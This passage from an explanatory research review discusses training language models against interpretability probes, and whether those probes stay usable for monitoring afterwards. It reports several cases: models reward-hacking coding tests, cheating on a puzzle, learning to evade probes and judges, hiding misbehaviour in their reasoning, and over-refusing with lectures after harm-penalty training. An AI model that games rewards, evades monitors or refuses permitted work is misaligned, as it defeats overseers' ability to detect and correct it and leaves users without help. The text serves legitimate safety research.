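| Corrections appear within the answer, and the model makes fewer errors in the rest of it | 35 |
| The corrections resolve false claims | 13 |

Most of the reduction therefore depends on running the probes while the model writes. The 58% reduction also involves generating 32 candidate corrections for each suspected error and using the probes to help choose the best. When corrections did not appear within the answer, the reduction was 31%. The untrained model achieved about the same reduction with the error-detecting probes and corrections within its answers. The 10 points are the clearest evidence that training itself changed the model, although training also made the corrections better.

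Many errors remain. The probes detected 56% of the trained model's hallucinations. Of those, the model corrected 22%, retracted 36%, and handled the other 42% badly.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did the final grading with the same prompts and tools it had used to produce the labels for the probes. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of false claim, both the reward and the final test will miss such claims. Prasad and colleagues reduced this risk by checking samples by hand, but a different grader would provide more independent evidence.

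### Why simple penalties can fail

Wong and colleagues had much less success with simple penalties. They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with ten seeds for each setting. In their coding task, a program earns 0.5 for being valid code and another 3 for passing the tests. Without a monitor, every run on the standard problems ended in hacking. They then subtracted 3 whenever a monitor, either a deception probe or a language model judge, raised an alarm. Most runs still ended in hacking.

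The rewards may be one reason. A successful hack earns 3.5. If a monitor is right 90% of the time, the penalty of 3 reduces this to 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 on average. An honest attempt succeeds about 35% of the time, so it earns an average of 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 = 1.55, or 1.25 after penalties for false alarms, which is more than hacking earns. But on test data, the actual probe caught only 51% of hacks and falsely flagged about 10% of other answers. At those rates, hacking earns about 1.97 and an honest attempt about 1.26, so hacking earns more even if the probe stays as accurate as it was before training.

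A monitor's accuracy before training is also a poor guide to how well it will work. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that made random errors. At 70% accuracy, these did at least as well as real monitors that had been more accurate before training. Random errors have no pattern for a model to learn. Without a monitor, hacking was also less common on easier problems (60% of runs), since honest attempts earned more.

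They used these findings to improve the monitors for two other tasks. They lowered the alarm threshold and replaced some hard problems with easier ones. They also used a more capable judge or, for probes, left flagged answers out of training instead of penalising them. The table gives the change in the rate of unwanted behaviour compared with training without a monitor.

| Task and unwanted behaviour | Simple probe | Improved probe | Improved judge |
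|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice: agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis | No reduction | −22.4 points | −23.2 points |
| Short biographies: inventing facts to seem detailed | No reduction | −9 points | −86.2 points |

The medical result shows that an imprecise probe can still be useful. At the new threshold, the probe flagged 75% of the sycophantic answers in a test set but also 48% of the non-sycophantic ones. These false alarms did little damage because they only removed answers from training rather than penalising them. Sycophancy fell to the level of a model trained without any reward for agreeing with patients, and medical accuracy fell by 1.2 points.

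The biography probe was trained on an existing collection of hallucinations. It caught 68% of those but only about 30% of the invented facts that appeared during the model's training. Its AUROC on test biographies was 0.68. Prasad and colleagues trained their probe for false claims on Gemma's own answers, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out examples. That may partly explain why they had more success with hallucinations, although their model was also three times as large and their method was quite different.

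An earlier study, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025), trained an even smaller model, Gemma-3-1B, to avoid toxic language. The study generated five answers to each toxic comment and used DPO to favour the one that a probe rated least toxic. The share of toxic answers fell from 23% to 14% with one probe and 15% with an average of ten. When a text classifier chose the answers instead, the share fell to 11%. This comparison favours the classifier, because it also measured the final toxicity.

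Wehner and Fritz also tried a probe penalty while the model learned to imitate toxic comments. On 100 test prompts, the model gave 38 toxic answers without the penalty and 35 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. All these results come from one seed, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy. They also cite Cundy and Gleave (2025), in which preference training with lie detectors produced either honesty or evasion, depending on the set-up.

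### Meeting the score without the intended behaviour

Training can improve a concept score in unwanted ways, because the score is only a proxy for the desired behaviour. Fel and colleagues saw this when they continued training against harmful answers, to 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama. The harm scores stayed low, at 0.01, but the models' answers to harmful requests grew to the 256-token limit and consisted of long moral lectures or strings of refusal phrases. When asked for a defamatory article, Mistral wrote that it was not a lawyer, condemned illegal activities, and went on in the same way.

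These lectures meet the requirement as written because they contain nothing harmful. A good refusal would take a sentence or two, but the reward depended only on harmfulness. The models also became less useful in general, with Mistral answering only 40% of the safe prompts and Llama 58%. Fel and colleagues conclude that training needs a further constraint, such as a limit on length or on how far the model may move from its starting point. Stopping training early also helps, but someone has to read the answers to know when to stop.

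The coding experiments had a more extreme version of the problem. In 12 of Wong and colleagues' 670 training runs, the model stopped trying to solve the problems and gave useless answers, such as a program that only prints "Hello, world!". In most of these runs, the penalty grew with the monitor's score. Suppose the penalty is six times the score, the highest weight they tried, and the monitor wrongly gives an honest but incorrect program a score of 0.3. The program then earns 0.5 − 1.8 = −1.3. An empty answer gets neither reward nor penalty, so it earns 0 and training favours it. At that weight, 40% of runs with this kind of penalty collapsed in this way.

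A probe's score can also depend on the length of the answer. Some of Wong and colleagues' early probes, which averaged over all the tokens or used only the last one, were very sensitive to length and became unreliable as answers grew longer during training. Wong and colleagues switched to a design that gives more weight to the most informative tokens. If a "deception" probe responds to length, a penalty based on it will also train the model to change the length of its answers.

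Finding such failures requires measuring things that the score leaves out. For example, a model could reduce its hallucinations just by making fewer claims, so Prasad and colleagues counted the claims. Without corrections in the text, the trained model made 63.4 claims per answer, compared with 63.6 for the original. Gemini rated the trained model's answer better in 50.9% of 1,000 blind comparisons, so quality apparently changed little. Scores on nine of ten standard tests stayed within about one point, and the score on the tenth, a test of general knowledge, fell by two. With corrections in the text, the trained model made 59.1 claims per answer, about 7% fewer than the original, so a small part of the 58% reduction in hallucinations may come from saying less.

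## Can the concept still be read after the model has been trained against its probe?

In most experiments so far, the concept can still be read, but often only with a new probe. The probe that supplied the training signal can lose much of its accuracy while a new linear probe, fitted to the changed activations, still detects the concept. In some experiments on image classifiers, even a new linear probe failed.

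### Five levels of monitoring

Whether a concept is still readable depends on how much of the monitor we are allowed to change. Fel and colleagues therefore distinguish five levels, each keeping less of the original linear probe than the one before.

| Level | Monitor | What stays as it was before training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe | Direction, type of probe, layer and model |
| 2 | A refitted linear probe | Type of probe, layer and model |
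| 3 | A refitted nonlinear probe | Layer and model |
| 4 | A probe on another layer | Model |
| 5 | Another model, which reads the input or output | Nothing |

Every level except level 1 needs a new monitor. Level 5 can detect a harmful answer, but it doesn't show whether the trained model's own activations still contain the concept.

*Refit the Probe* (2026) also recommends refitting after someone deletes a probe's direction, since the deletion does not remove what the probe read.

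### Two ways to lower a score

Suppose a model answers a request harmfully half the time, and a probe scores the harmful answer 3 and the harmless one 0. The average penalty is 1.5. Training can reduce it to 0.3 by making the model give the harmful answer only 10% of the time. It can also reduce it to 0.3 by changing the activations so that the same harmful answer scores 0.6, while the model still gives that answer half the time.

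The two possibilities correspond to two terms in the gradient, which gives the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest. If C(τ) is the concept cost of an answer τ and π(τ) is the probability that the model gives it, then

gradient of the average cost = average of C(τ) ∇log π(τ) + average of ∇C(τ).

Training moves the weights in the opposite direction. The first term makes high-cost answers less likely. The second passes through the probe into the activations and lowers the cost of an answer the model has already written. Here, "reward only" means training with the first term alone, and "direct gradients" means training that includes the second.

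A developer can drop the second term by treating each score as a fixed number. The activations, and therefore the scores, can still drift as the model learns, because the weights that produce the activations also produce the text.

Scoring the text with a frozen copy of the model removes that possibility, because the score then depends only on the text. But the original probe may still become less accurate on the trained model, whose activations continue to change.

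### What the probes read after training

Fel and colleagues ran the same texts through the model at different stages of training so they could measure changes in its activations separately from changes in what it writes. The table gives balanced accuracy for Countdown, the number puzzle with a forbidden file, and AUROC for the other tasks.

| Task and length of training | How the score entered training | Original probe, before | Original probe, after | Refitted linear probe |
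|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 150 updates | Direct gradients | 0.98 | 0.57 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Countdown, 150 updates | Reward only | 0.98 | 0.87 to 0.90 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| Harmful answers, 50 updates | Direct gradients | 0.87 | 0.58 to 0.64 | 0.84 to 0.86 |
| Harmful answers, 400 updates (Mistral) | Direct gradients | 0.87 | 0.30 | 0.83 to 0.87 |
| Sycophancy, 975 updates | Reliance penalty | 0.981 | 0.931 | 1.00 |

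On Countdown, all these penalties nearly eliminated cheating, so one could not tell from the model's behaviour that the original probe had become little better than guessing. But balanced accuracy depends on the probe's threshold. If training lowered all the probe's scores together, a new threshold would recover some of the lost accuracy without changing the probe's direction.

AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the original probe did get worse at ranking on harmful answers. When the same probe supplied only a reward, its AUROC stayed between 0.84 and 0.86. In a more controlled comparison, Fel and colleagues added a direct-gradient penalty to a penalty computed on a frozen copy. With the added penalty, the original probe's AUROC at the end of training was 0.67 instead of 0.82 on Mistral, and 0.74 instead of 0.84 on Llama. Each of these settings had only one seed, but the results all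 suggest that direct gradients are the main cause.

After 400 updates, the original probe's AUROC was 0.30, which means it usually ranked safe answers as more harmful than harmful ones. Reversing its ranking would give 0.70, but one would need labelled examples to know that it should be reversed.

An old probe on a different layer is an unreliable backup. The penalty acted at layer 19, but probes fitted before training lost accuracy from about layer 6 onwards. The angle between the old and new concept directions is also a poor warning sign, because the direction along which activations change with a concept can move a long way without ruining a probe that detects the concept. With direct gradients, the difference of means for harmfulness rotated by up to 62 degrees on Mistral. With a reward from the frozen copy, it rotated by about 50 degrees, yet the original probe's AUROC was still 0.84.

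The level of monitoring also matters for interpreting *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*. Libon and colleagues (2026) trained models with direct gradients and kept updating the probe as the activations changed. Linear probes fitted afterwards had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 to 0.89 before training, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99 before. These figures are for the best layer, on test examples from the same collection as the probe's training data. The title is therefore accurate for a refitted linear probe under these conditions. But when Fel and colleagues used this training method, the original probe was among those that fell to between 0.58 and 0.64.

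When Libon and colleagues kept the probe fixed during training, the penalty fell to zero but the harm score stayed above 0.40. Anyone who watched only the penalty would have concluded that the training had worked.

The perfect score for sycophancy is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test replies come from the same ten templates as the examples used to fit the new probe. The model gives in in five of the templates and holds firm in the other five, and a probe could separate the two groups by recognising an apology. The readings also come from a single training run of the 7-billion-parameter model.

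Reward-only training can harm the probe. Wong and colleagues found that a reward-only probe penalty also shifted the activations the probe scores in their coding task, while leaving flagged answers out of training did not.

Training can make a probe less accurate even when it doesn't involve the probe. *Represented but misread* (2026) examined post-training, the later stages of training that turn a base model into an assistant. Probes for a text's authorship transferred from the base model with little loss at the positions of the text, but less well at the position where the model forms its answer. An original probe's result under the concept penalty should therefore be compared with its result on a model trained without the penalty. For harmfulness, the AUROC on such a model was still 0.87, so ordinary training doesn't explain the fall under the penalty.

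### Three places the concept can go

When the original probe fails, the concept may have moved to a new direction, disappeared from the layer, or survived in a form that no linear probe can read. Fel and colleagues observed all three in the landbird and waterbird classifier, where the unwanted concept is the background.

| What happened to the concept | Refitted linear probe | Refitted nonlinear probe | Monitor that detects the concept |
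|---|---|---|---|
| It moved to a new direction | Works | Works | A refitted linear probe |
| It disappeared from the layer | Fails | Fails | None at that layer, so only another layer or another model can help |
| It survived in a nonlinear form | Fails | Works | A nonlinear probe at that layer, or a new linear probe a few layers later |

Penalizing a fixed background direction improved worst-group accuracy, but the concept moved: the current difference of means drifted away from the penalized direction. Fel and colleagues therefore recomputed the direction during training, usually every 100 steps. When they recomputed it every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95% and stayed there. With 5,000 steps between updates, the classifier's reliance on the background could grow back before the next one.

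Information about the concept was lost with the penalties that multiply the slope by the concept coordinate, because the encoder can reduce these penalties by shrinking the coordinate. In one set of runs at the last layer, the original probe fell almost to chance, and new linear and nonlinear probes both fell from 0.98 to 0.84, so information about the background was partly gone. The developer loses a monitor when this happens. The background stayed readable when the gradient through the coordinate was blocked or when only the slope was penalised. At a middle layer, the original probe stayed at 0.98 or above with every reliance penalty.

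A failed probe is weak evidence that a concept has disappeared, because a more powerful probe, or one trained on more examples, might still find it. The evidence is stronger at the last layer because the nonlinear probe there was more powerful than the head, so if the probe can't recover the background, the head probably can't either.

Fel and colleagues trained a whole classifier while applying LEACE at a middle layer. LEACE edits activations so that their average is the same with and without a concept. At that layer, the original linear probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a refitted linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98, so the concept was still readable in nonlinear form. Linear probes could read it again two layers later.

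A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose an activation has two entries, each either 1 or −1. When the concept is present the entries have the same sign, and when it is absent they have opposite signs:

| Concept | Possible activations | Average | Product of the entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | (1, 1) and (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | 1 |
| Absent | (1, −1) and (−1, 1) | (0, 0) | −1 |

The difference between the two groups' means is zero, so no straight line separates them. But a probe that multiplies the entries is always right. Later layers of a network can compute something close to this product, which is why linear probes can become accurate again in those layers.

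This case came from erasing a concept rather than penalising a model for using it. In the harmfulness runs, which did use a penalty, a nonlinear probe did only 0.02 to 0.04 better than a linear one, about the same advantage as in a model trained without the penalty. So there is little sign that harmfulness had taken a nonlinear form there.

### Why a fixed constraint moves the concept

Fel and colleagues explain the move to a new direction with a network of two linear layers. Its input x contains a wanted feature c and an unwanted feature u. The encoder computes the activation z = Wx. A fixed projection P then deletes the direction a that represented u at the start, and the head computes

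ŷ = w·Pz.

Deleting the direction is the limiting case of a very strong penalty on it. Training minimises the average of ½δ², where δ = ŷ − y is the error. Since the output equals (Pw)·(Wx), a small training step of size η changes the encoder by

ΔW = −η (Pw) × average of (δxᵀ).

One column of W, written W_u, is the direction along which u moves the activation. For that column, the formula becomes

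ΔW_u = −η (Pw) × average of (δu).

Suppose that before the deletion the model made the best possible linear prediction, in which u had the coefficient β. Suppose also that u is independent of c and has mean 0 and variance 1. Deleting a removes the term βu from the prediction, so the average of δu is −β, and therefore

ΔW_u = ηβ Pw.

The old representation of u along a doesn't change, because Pw has no component along a. A new representation grows along Pw, the direction through which the head already reads the wanted feature. It starts growing at the first step, even if the deletion left no trace of u, because the size of the step depends on the error and the head.

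For example, let the correct output be c + u, where c also has mean 0 and variance 1. The activation starts as (c, u), the head adds the two entries, and the projection deletes the second. The output is now c, so the error is −u. With η = 0.1, the first step changes the activation to (c + 0.1u, u), and the output becomes c + 0.1u. After the second step, the coefficient of u in the output is about 0.19, and further steps move it towards 1.

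At every step, the output ignores the second entry, so the model meets a requirement not to rely on that direction. A probe that reads the second entry before the deletion also works as well as ever. Yet the output depends on u again, through the first entry. The original probe can therefore keep working even when a reliance requirement no longer has its intended effect. To check for that effect, one has to look for the concept in the part of the activation that the head uses.

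Fel and colleagues show that residual networks, in which each block adds its output to its input, behave similarly. Every block before the deletion receives a training signal to restore the concept.

The calculation also suggests that shorter training can help when the wanted feature partly predicts the unwanted one. The model first uses both features to compensate for the deletion, and only later shifts weight back to the unwanted one. If the features have a correlation of 0.95, stopping at the best moment leaves 53% of the original reliance on the unwanted feature and about 2% of the extra loss caused by the deletion. With no correlation, reducing the extra loss that far would restore about 86% of the reliance. These figures are for a simplified linear model, and in practice nobody knows the best moment in advance.

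### Slow and frequent refits

Since a fixed constraint lets the concept return in a different direction, a possible remedy is to find the new direction regularly and delete it too. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network with six wanted features and one unwanted feature. After a first deletion, they trained the network for 6,000 more steps and refitted the deleted direction at intervals. R² is the share of the unwanted feature's variation that a probe explains.

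| Interval between refits | R² of a linear probe | Model's accuracy just after another deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 20 steps or more | 0.90 to 0.93 | About 50% |
| 10 steps or fewer | At most 0.014 | 80% |

The best possible accuracy was 80.6% with the unwanted feature and 65.2% without it. With slow refits, the network rebuilt a linear representation of the unwanted feature each time, so a linear probe could find it. Deleting the feature again reduced accuracy to about chance, because the rebuilt feature shared its direction with some of the wanted ones.

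With frequent refits, a linear probe could barely detect the unwanted feature. But the model's accuracy was well above 65.2%, so it must still have been using the feature, and a nonlinear probe read it with an R² of 0.99. The linear representation grows back quickly after each refit, whereas the nonlinear one grows slowly because later layers have to learn to use it. Frequent refits therefore keep removing the linear representation while the nonlinear one has time to develop.

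That table comes from one seed, and the boundary between slow and frequent refitting is not fixed. In a similar experiment with five seeds and a refit every 20 steps, the feature was mostly linear at first. After about 600 to 800 steps, the model reached nearly full accuracy just after a deletion. By the end, a linear probe's R² was 0.12 to 0.27, while a nonlinear probe's was about 0.95. A refit interval that seems safe in a short run may therefore fail in a longer one.

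A nonlinear probe's success is not enough to show circumvention, because such a probe can read the concept's nonlinear form with an R² of 0.94 or more even in an untrained network of this kind. A more informative test compares the model's accuracy just after a fresh deletion with the best accuracy possible without the concept. The best possible accuracy is known for the toy network, but for a real task it has to be estimated, for example from data in which the unwanted concept doesn't help.

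A linear head, which only takes weighted sums, also can't use the nonlinear form. When Fel and colleagues removed the block after the deletion and left a linear head, the network couldn't recover, and repeated refits reduced its accuracy to chance.

### Training against several probes

Another possible safeguard is to train against many probes, or to keep some out of training and use them only for checking. Wehner and Fritz tried both in their toxicity study. They trained each probe on a different set of 500 examples, and the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25. The table gives AUROC after training. "Preference training" is DPO on pairs of answers, and "imitation" is training on toxic comments, with direct gradients from any probe penalty.

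| Training | Probes used in training | Held-out probes | Retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference training, text classifier chooses | None | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Preference training, one probe chooses | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Preference training, ten probes choose | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Imitation, no penalty | None | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Imitation, penalty from one probe | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
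| Imitation, penalty from ten probes | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

Wehner and Fritz conclude that varied probes bring little practical benefit when one can retrain a probe afterwards. The imitation results fit this, since retrained probes did about as well with a penalty as without one. In preference training, however, the retrained probes were never better than the held-out ones, so retraining didn't recover anything. Ten probes looked better than one in that setting, but with one noisy seed the difference may be chance.

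The lowest scores followed training with a text classifier, which used no probe. Wehner and Fritz suggest that choosing answers by probe score favors keeping the features the probe reads. The toxic answers that remain after a classifier has removed the obvious ones may also be harder for probes to detect. The study can't distinguish these explanations, or show whether training removed toxic content from the model or only stopped the model from writing it.

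### What refitting needs

Refitting works well in these experiments, but the language models have only 1 to 14 billion parameters, and most of the reinforcement learning runs last 50 to 150 updates. Fel and colleagues say it remains open whether the favourable results will hold for the largest models and full-length training. They also don't claim that their three outcomes are the only ones. For instance, a concept could spread across several layers or token positions, and a probe that reads one layer at one position might miss it.

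Refitting also needs labelled examples. Running old labelled texts through the changed model takes little compute, and Libon and colleagues did this throughout training with 750 harmful and 750 harmless answers. But such texts show how the model represents writing that it may no longer produce. Someone also has to label the model's new outputs to find out whether a refitted probe works on them, and after successful training few of these outputs will contain the unwanted behaviour. On Countdown, a file log identifies every case of cheating, but no such record exists for deception, where a probe would be most useful.

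## Should concept requirements be used in training or kept for checking?

A developer can use a concept requirement to train a model or to check whether the model has gone wrong. Critics argue that training on a requirement makes it unreliable for checking. So far this has mostly been too pessimistic, because someone with labelled examples could usually build a new probe after training, but the evidence comes from small models and short training runs.

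### The case for keeping them out of training

Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) quotes two well-known statements of the objection to using interpretability tools in training. In 2022 the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts favours better thoughts, but also bad thoughts that are harder to detect. He wrote: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025) made this a rule that developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on the tools for examining that process. His reason was that developers use those tools to detect when a model is misbehaving.

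Once a model has been trained against a deception probe, a low score on that probe is much weaker evidence of honesty, because the probe may have stopped working. Byrnes agrees that this makes the straightforward version of such training a bad idea for language models, unless the detection tools become good enough to catch every problematic thought, which Byrnes considers unlikely.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker et al., 2025) examines the reasoning that models write before they answer. According to Wong and colleagues' summary, penalising cheating that a monitor finds in this reasoning can make the reasoning misleading without stopping the cheating. Wong and colleagues found that a small model can also learn to evade probes and judges that affect only its reward.

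Losing such a record would matter to people investigating AI incidents. Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that investigators of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, relied on transcripts of AI agents reasoning about the attack. Levine adds that newer models can increasingly reason without writing anything down, which would leave investigators more dependent on activations.

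A commenter on Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the model's written reasoning and then its activations, while a developer who trains on activations has no deeper level left to check. The commenter expects companies to adopt any useful method unless someone has already shown that it damages monitoring, but thinks they should wait for evidence that it does not.

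### The case for training on them

Training on behaviour alone does not determine how a model solves its task. Levine gives the example of networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite mathematical group. Several algorithms fit the training data equally well, and the random seed affects which one a network learns. Two networks with the same training loss can therefore behave differently on unfamiliar inputs.

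Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* (2026) illustrates the same problem with a training text in which the writer does arithmetic while talking like a pirate. A model trained on many such texts gets better at arithmetic and also learns to talk like a pirate. The essay proposes using the model's internal concepts to choose which of these lessons the model keeps. It acknowledges that more examples would solve the pirate problem, but only because a person can see what is wrong with the text. Goodfire also produced the studies by Fel and colleagues and by Prasad and colleagues, so much of the favourable evidence comes from a company with an interest in the method.

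Nanda, a co-author of Wong and colleagues' study, thinks that some requirements may be easier to state over activations, such as whether a model acted for the right reasons, or whether it behaved well only because it knew that someone was watching. Nanda argues that all training optimises a stand-in for what the developer wants. Whether that is acceptable for behaviour but not for activations depends on facts that nobody yet knows. Nanda also questions how much there is to lose, because in February 2026 Nanda trusted no lie detector, and probes for misuse were the only use of activations that had clearly proved important.

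Nanda and Goodfire both expect the outcome to depend on what else the model could learn. If the model can do well on the task only by breaking the probe, the probe has to withstand a lot of training, but if it can also learn an honest solution, breaking the probe only has to be harder than learning that solution. The experiments fit this idea, though they also differ in other ways. In Countdown, the number puzzle with a forbidden file, a model could earn the full reward honestly, and penalties nearly eliminated cheating. In Wong and colleagues' coding task, honest attempts succeeded only about 35% of the time, and simple penalties mostly failed.

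Fel and colleagues accept that models circumvent probes, but argue that this is a reason to measure the problem carefully rather than avoid the method. The forms of circumvention they found follow from the training objective, and a suitable new probe can detect traces of each, except when the concept disappears from the layer. They add that leaving probes out of the loss doesn't remove all pressure on monitoring, because developers already adjust rewards after they see a model cheat.

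### What the two sides assume

Both sides are extrapolating to larger models. Fel and colleagues cite research suggesting that larger models represent abstract concepts in more readable ways. That should help new probes, but it doesn't show how those representations will change under training. Nanda sees little immediate risk because adding activations to a large company's training system would be a major nuisance. A commenter who works through the necessary changes estimates they would take a few days at most, so the inconvenience may offer little protection.

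Training length matters more for interpreting the existing results. Fel and colleagues warn that a method can be harmless in a short run but circumvent its monitor in a longer one. Nonlinear forms of a concept are the hardest to detect and develop slowly, so most of the experiments may have stopped before they had time to appear.

The claim that failures are detectable also depends on having labelled examples from the changed model. Wong and colleagues tested how much such examples help by training a probe on answers from three earlier runs of their coding task. When they repeated those runs with the probe in place, hacking never took over, and the probe gave the same text the same scores on the trained model's activations as on the original model's. The probe also suppressed hacking in seven runs with the training data in a different order, but its scores were 0.32 lower on the trained model's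 activations than on the original model's, on a scale from 0 to 1. The drop was 0.24 for a probe built from other data.

Relevant labels therefore improved behaviour but did not reliably protect the probe from drift. A developer could detect this drift without new labels by running the same texts through both models. Checking whether a replacement probe is correct does require new labels, which are hard to get for deception.

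### Keeping a check while training

One compromise is to train with some probes and keep others for auditing. How much this helps depends on whether the probes make the same mistakes. Suppose each of two probes misses 10% of deceptive answers. If their errors are independent, only 1% of deceptive answers get past both, but if they miss the same answers, the second probe catches nothing extra. Real monitors' errors tend to have patterns, unlike those of the monitors Wong and colleagues simulated.

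The direct evidence for held-out probes is encouraging but narrow. In Wehner and Fritz's toxicity experiments, held-out probes stayed accurate when other probes supplied the training signal, but the two sets of probes differed only in their training examples. Using a different layer doesn't make a probe independent either, since old probes on other layers also lost accuracy in Fel and colleagues' experiments.

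Goodfire suggests a wider separation, in which developers would train with tools that need little compute and save more compute-intensive ones for a thorough test before release. One candidate for that test is an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Goodfire calls this solution hypothetical and concedes that the most successful tools so far share an assumption about how networks represent concepts, so a change that makes one tool fail may also make the others fail.

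Researchers also disagree about how often to update the training probe. Nanda expects that retraining it regularly, say every 100 steps, would make the training more effective but eventually produce a model that is hard to probe at all. A commenter objects that if a concept has so far moved only to new linear directions, it will probably keep doing so. Fel and colleagues' toy network supports Nanda, since frequent refits left the concept in a form that no linear probe could read. But new linear probes still worked on the models that Libon and colleagues trained against a continually updated probe, which supports the commenter, although those runs were short.

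Scoring with a frozen copy of the model is better supported by evidence. Prasad and colleagues used one to reduce hallucinations, and Goodfire reports that the method kept working over billions of tokens of reinforcement learning and that the probe could still detect hallucinations in the trained model. In Fel and colleagues' experiments on harmful answers, scoring with a frozen copy produced the lowest harm scores and did little damage to the original probe. But they warn that longer training can degrade that probe even when the scoring model is frozen. The text can also become unlike anything in the probe's training data.

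A frozen copy cannot be used to score a reliance requirement, because what an output depends on is determined by the trained model's own computation. Scoring with a frozen copy, the safest method, therefore works only for expression requirements.

Separate tests of behaviour, such as the swapped backgrounds for the birds and the file log in Countdown, work for both kinds of requirement. They provided the strongest evidence that concept training changes models. When only another model can judge the behaviour, the choice of judge matters. Wong and colleagues found that more capable judges lost less accuracy during training. Letting the judge reason first helped one model and hurt another. No behavioural test can rule out that a model behaves well only when it detects a test, which is one reason to read activations.

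Some evidence also supports limiting the length of training. With direct gradients, the original harmfulness probe on Mistral was much worse after 400 updates than after 50. But a short run won't prevent the move to a new linear direction, which can start at the first step. No one has established a safe length for a large model.

Levine suggests using training differently, to make a network's concepts easier to read from the start. Networks often store more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concept directions overlap and interfere with one another. A training penalty could reduce the overlap, but it might also reduce performance. This is still an open problem, even for a toy network in which every concept is known.

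### Selection without gradients

Byrnes describes a design in which the reward never directly changes the part of the system that the probe reads, and compares it to the human brain, where a reward can change what people want without directly changing what they believe. Language models aren't divided this way. One commenter suggests letting the reward update only chosen parameters, but it isn't clear that suitable parameters exist.

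Even this design would leave some pressure on the probe. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans and only one triggers the alarm. The reward doesn't create the undetected plan, but it makes that plan more common if the system happens to try it.

Developers can optimise a model to pass a concept check without using a probe in training, if they keep the versions that pass and discard the rest. This can happen in ordinary development, which Goodfire describes as a cycle of training a model, evaluating it, adjusting the set-up and training again.

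Suppose that 5% of candidate versions are faulty, and that the check passes every sound version and 10% of the faulty ones. Out of 10,000 first versions, 9,500 are sound and pass. Of the 500 faulty ones, 50 pass and 450 fail. The share of faulty versions among those that pass is

50 / (9,500 + 50) ≈ 0.5%.

The check has cut the fault rate almost tenfold. But developers will revise each of the 450 projects that failed until a version passes, so the final fault rate depends on what the revisions do.

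| How developers revise the 450 rejected versions | Faulty versions among the 10,000 finally accepted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| They start again, with a new and independent 5% chance of a fault | 52 | 0.5% |
| They remove the fault in three cases out of four, and otherwise only change what the check reads | about 163 | 1.6% |
| They remove the fault in half the cases | 275 | 2.8% |
| They only ever change what the check reads | 500 | 5% |

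In the last row, the developers end up with as many faulty models as they would without the check, and all of them have passed it.

A faulty model can eventually pass the check even if nobody trains it to do so. Suppose the fault comes from the training data, and developers respond to each failure by retraining on the same data with a new random seed. If every new version is still faulty and has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of ten passes is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. With 22 versions, it is 90%. Developers therefore need to know how many versions failed before one passed, and whether anyone found and removed the cause of the fault.

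Fel and colleagues' harmfulness experiments may contain a mild case of this. They used one set of safe prompts to help choose among trained models. Even before training, Mistral answered more of those prompts than of new ones, with a gap of 7 points. The gap grew to 13 points in the selected model, and selection probably accounts for some of the increase.

Keeping a probe out of the loss isn't enough to keep it independent. If developers use a held-out probe to choose between versions of a model, it becomes part of the selection. They then need another check for the version they intend to release, using examples that played no part in earlier decisions. If that version fails and they revise it in response, the final check becomes part of the selection too.
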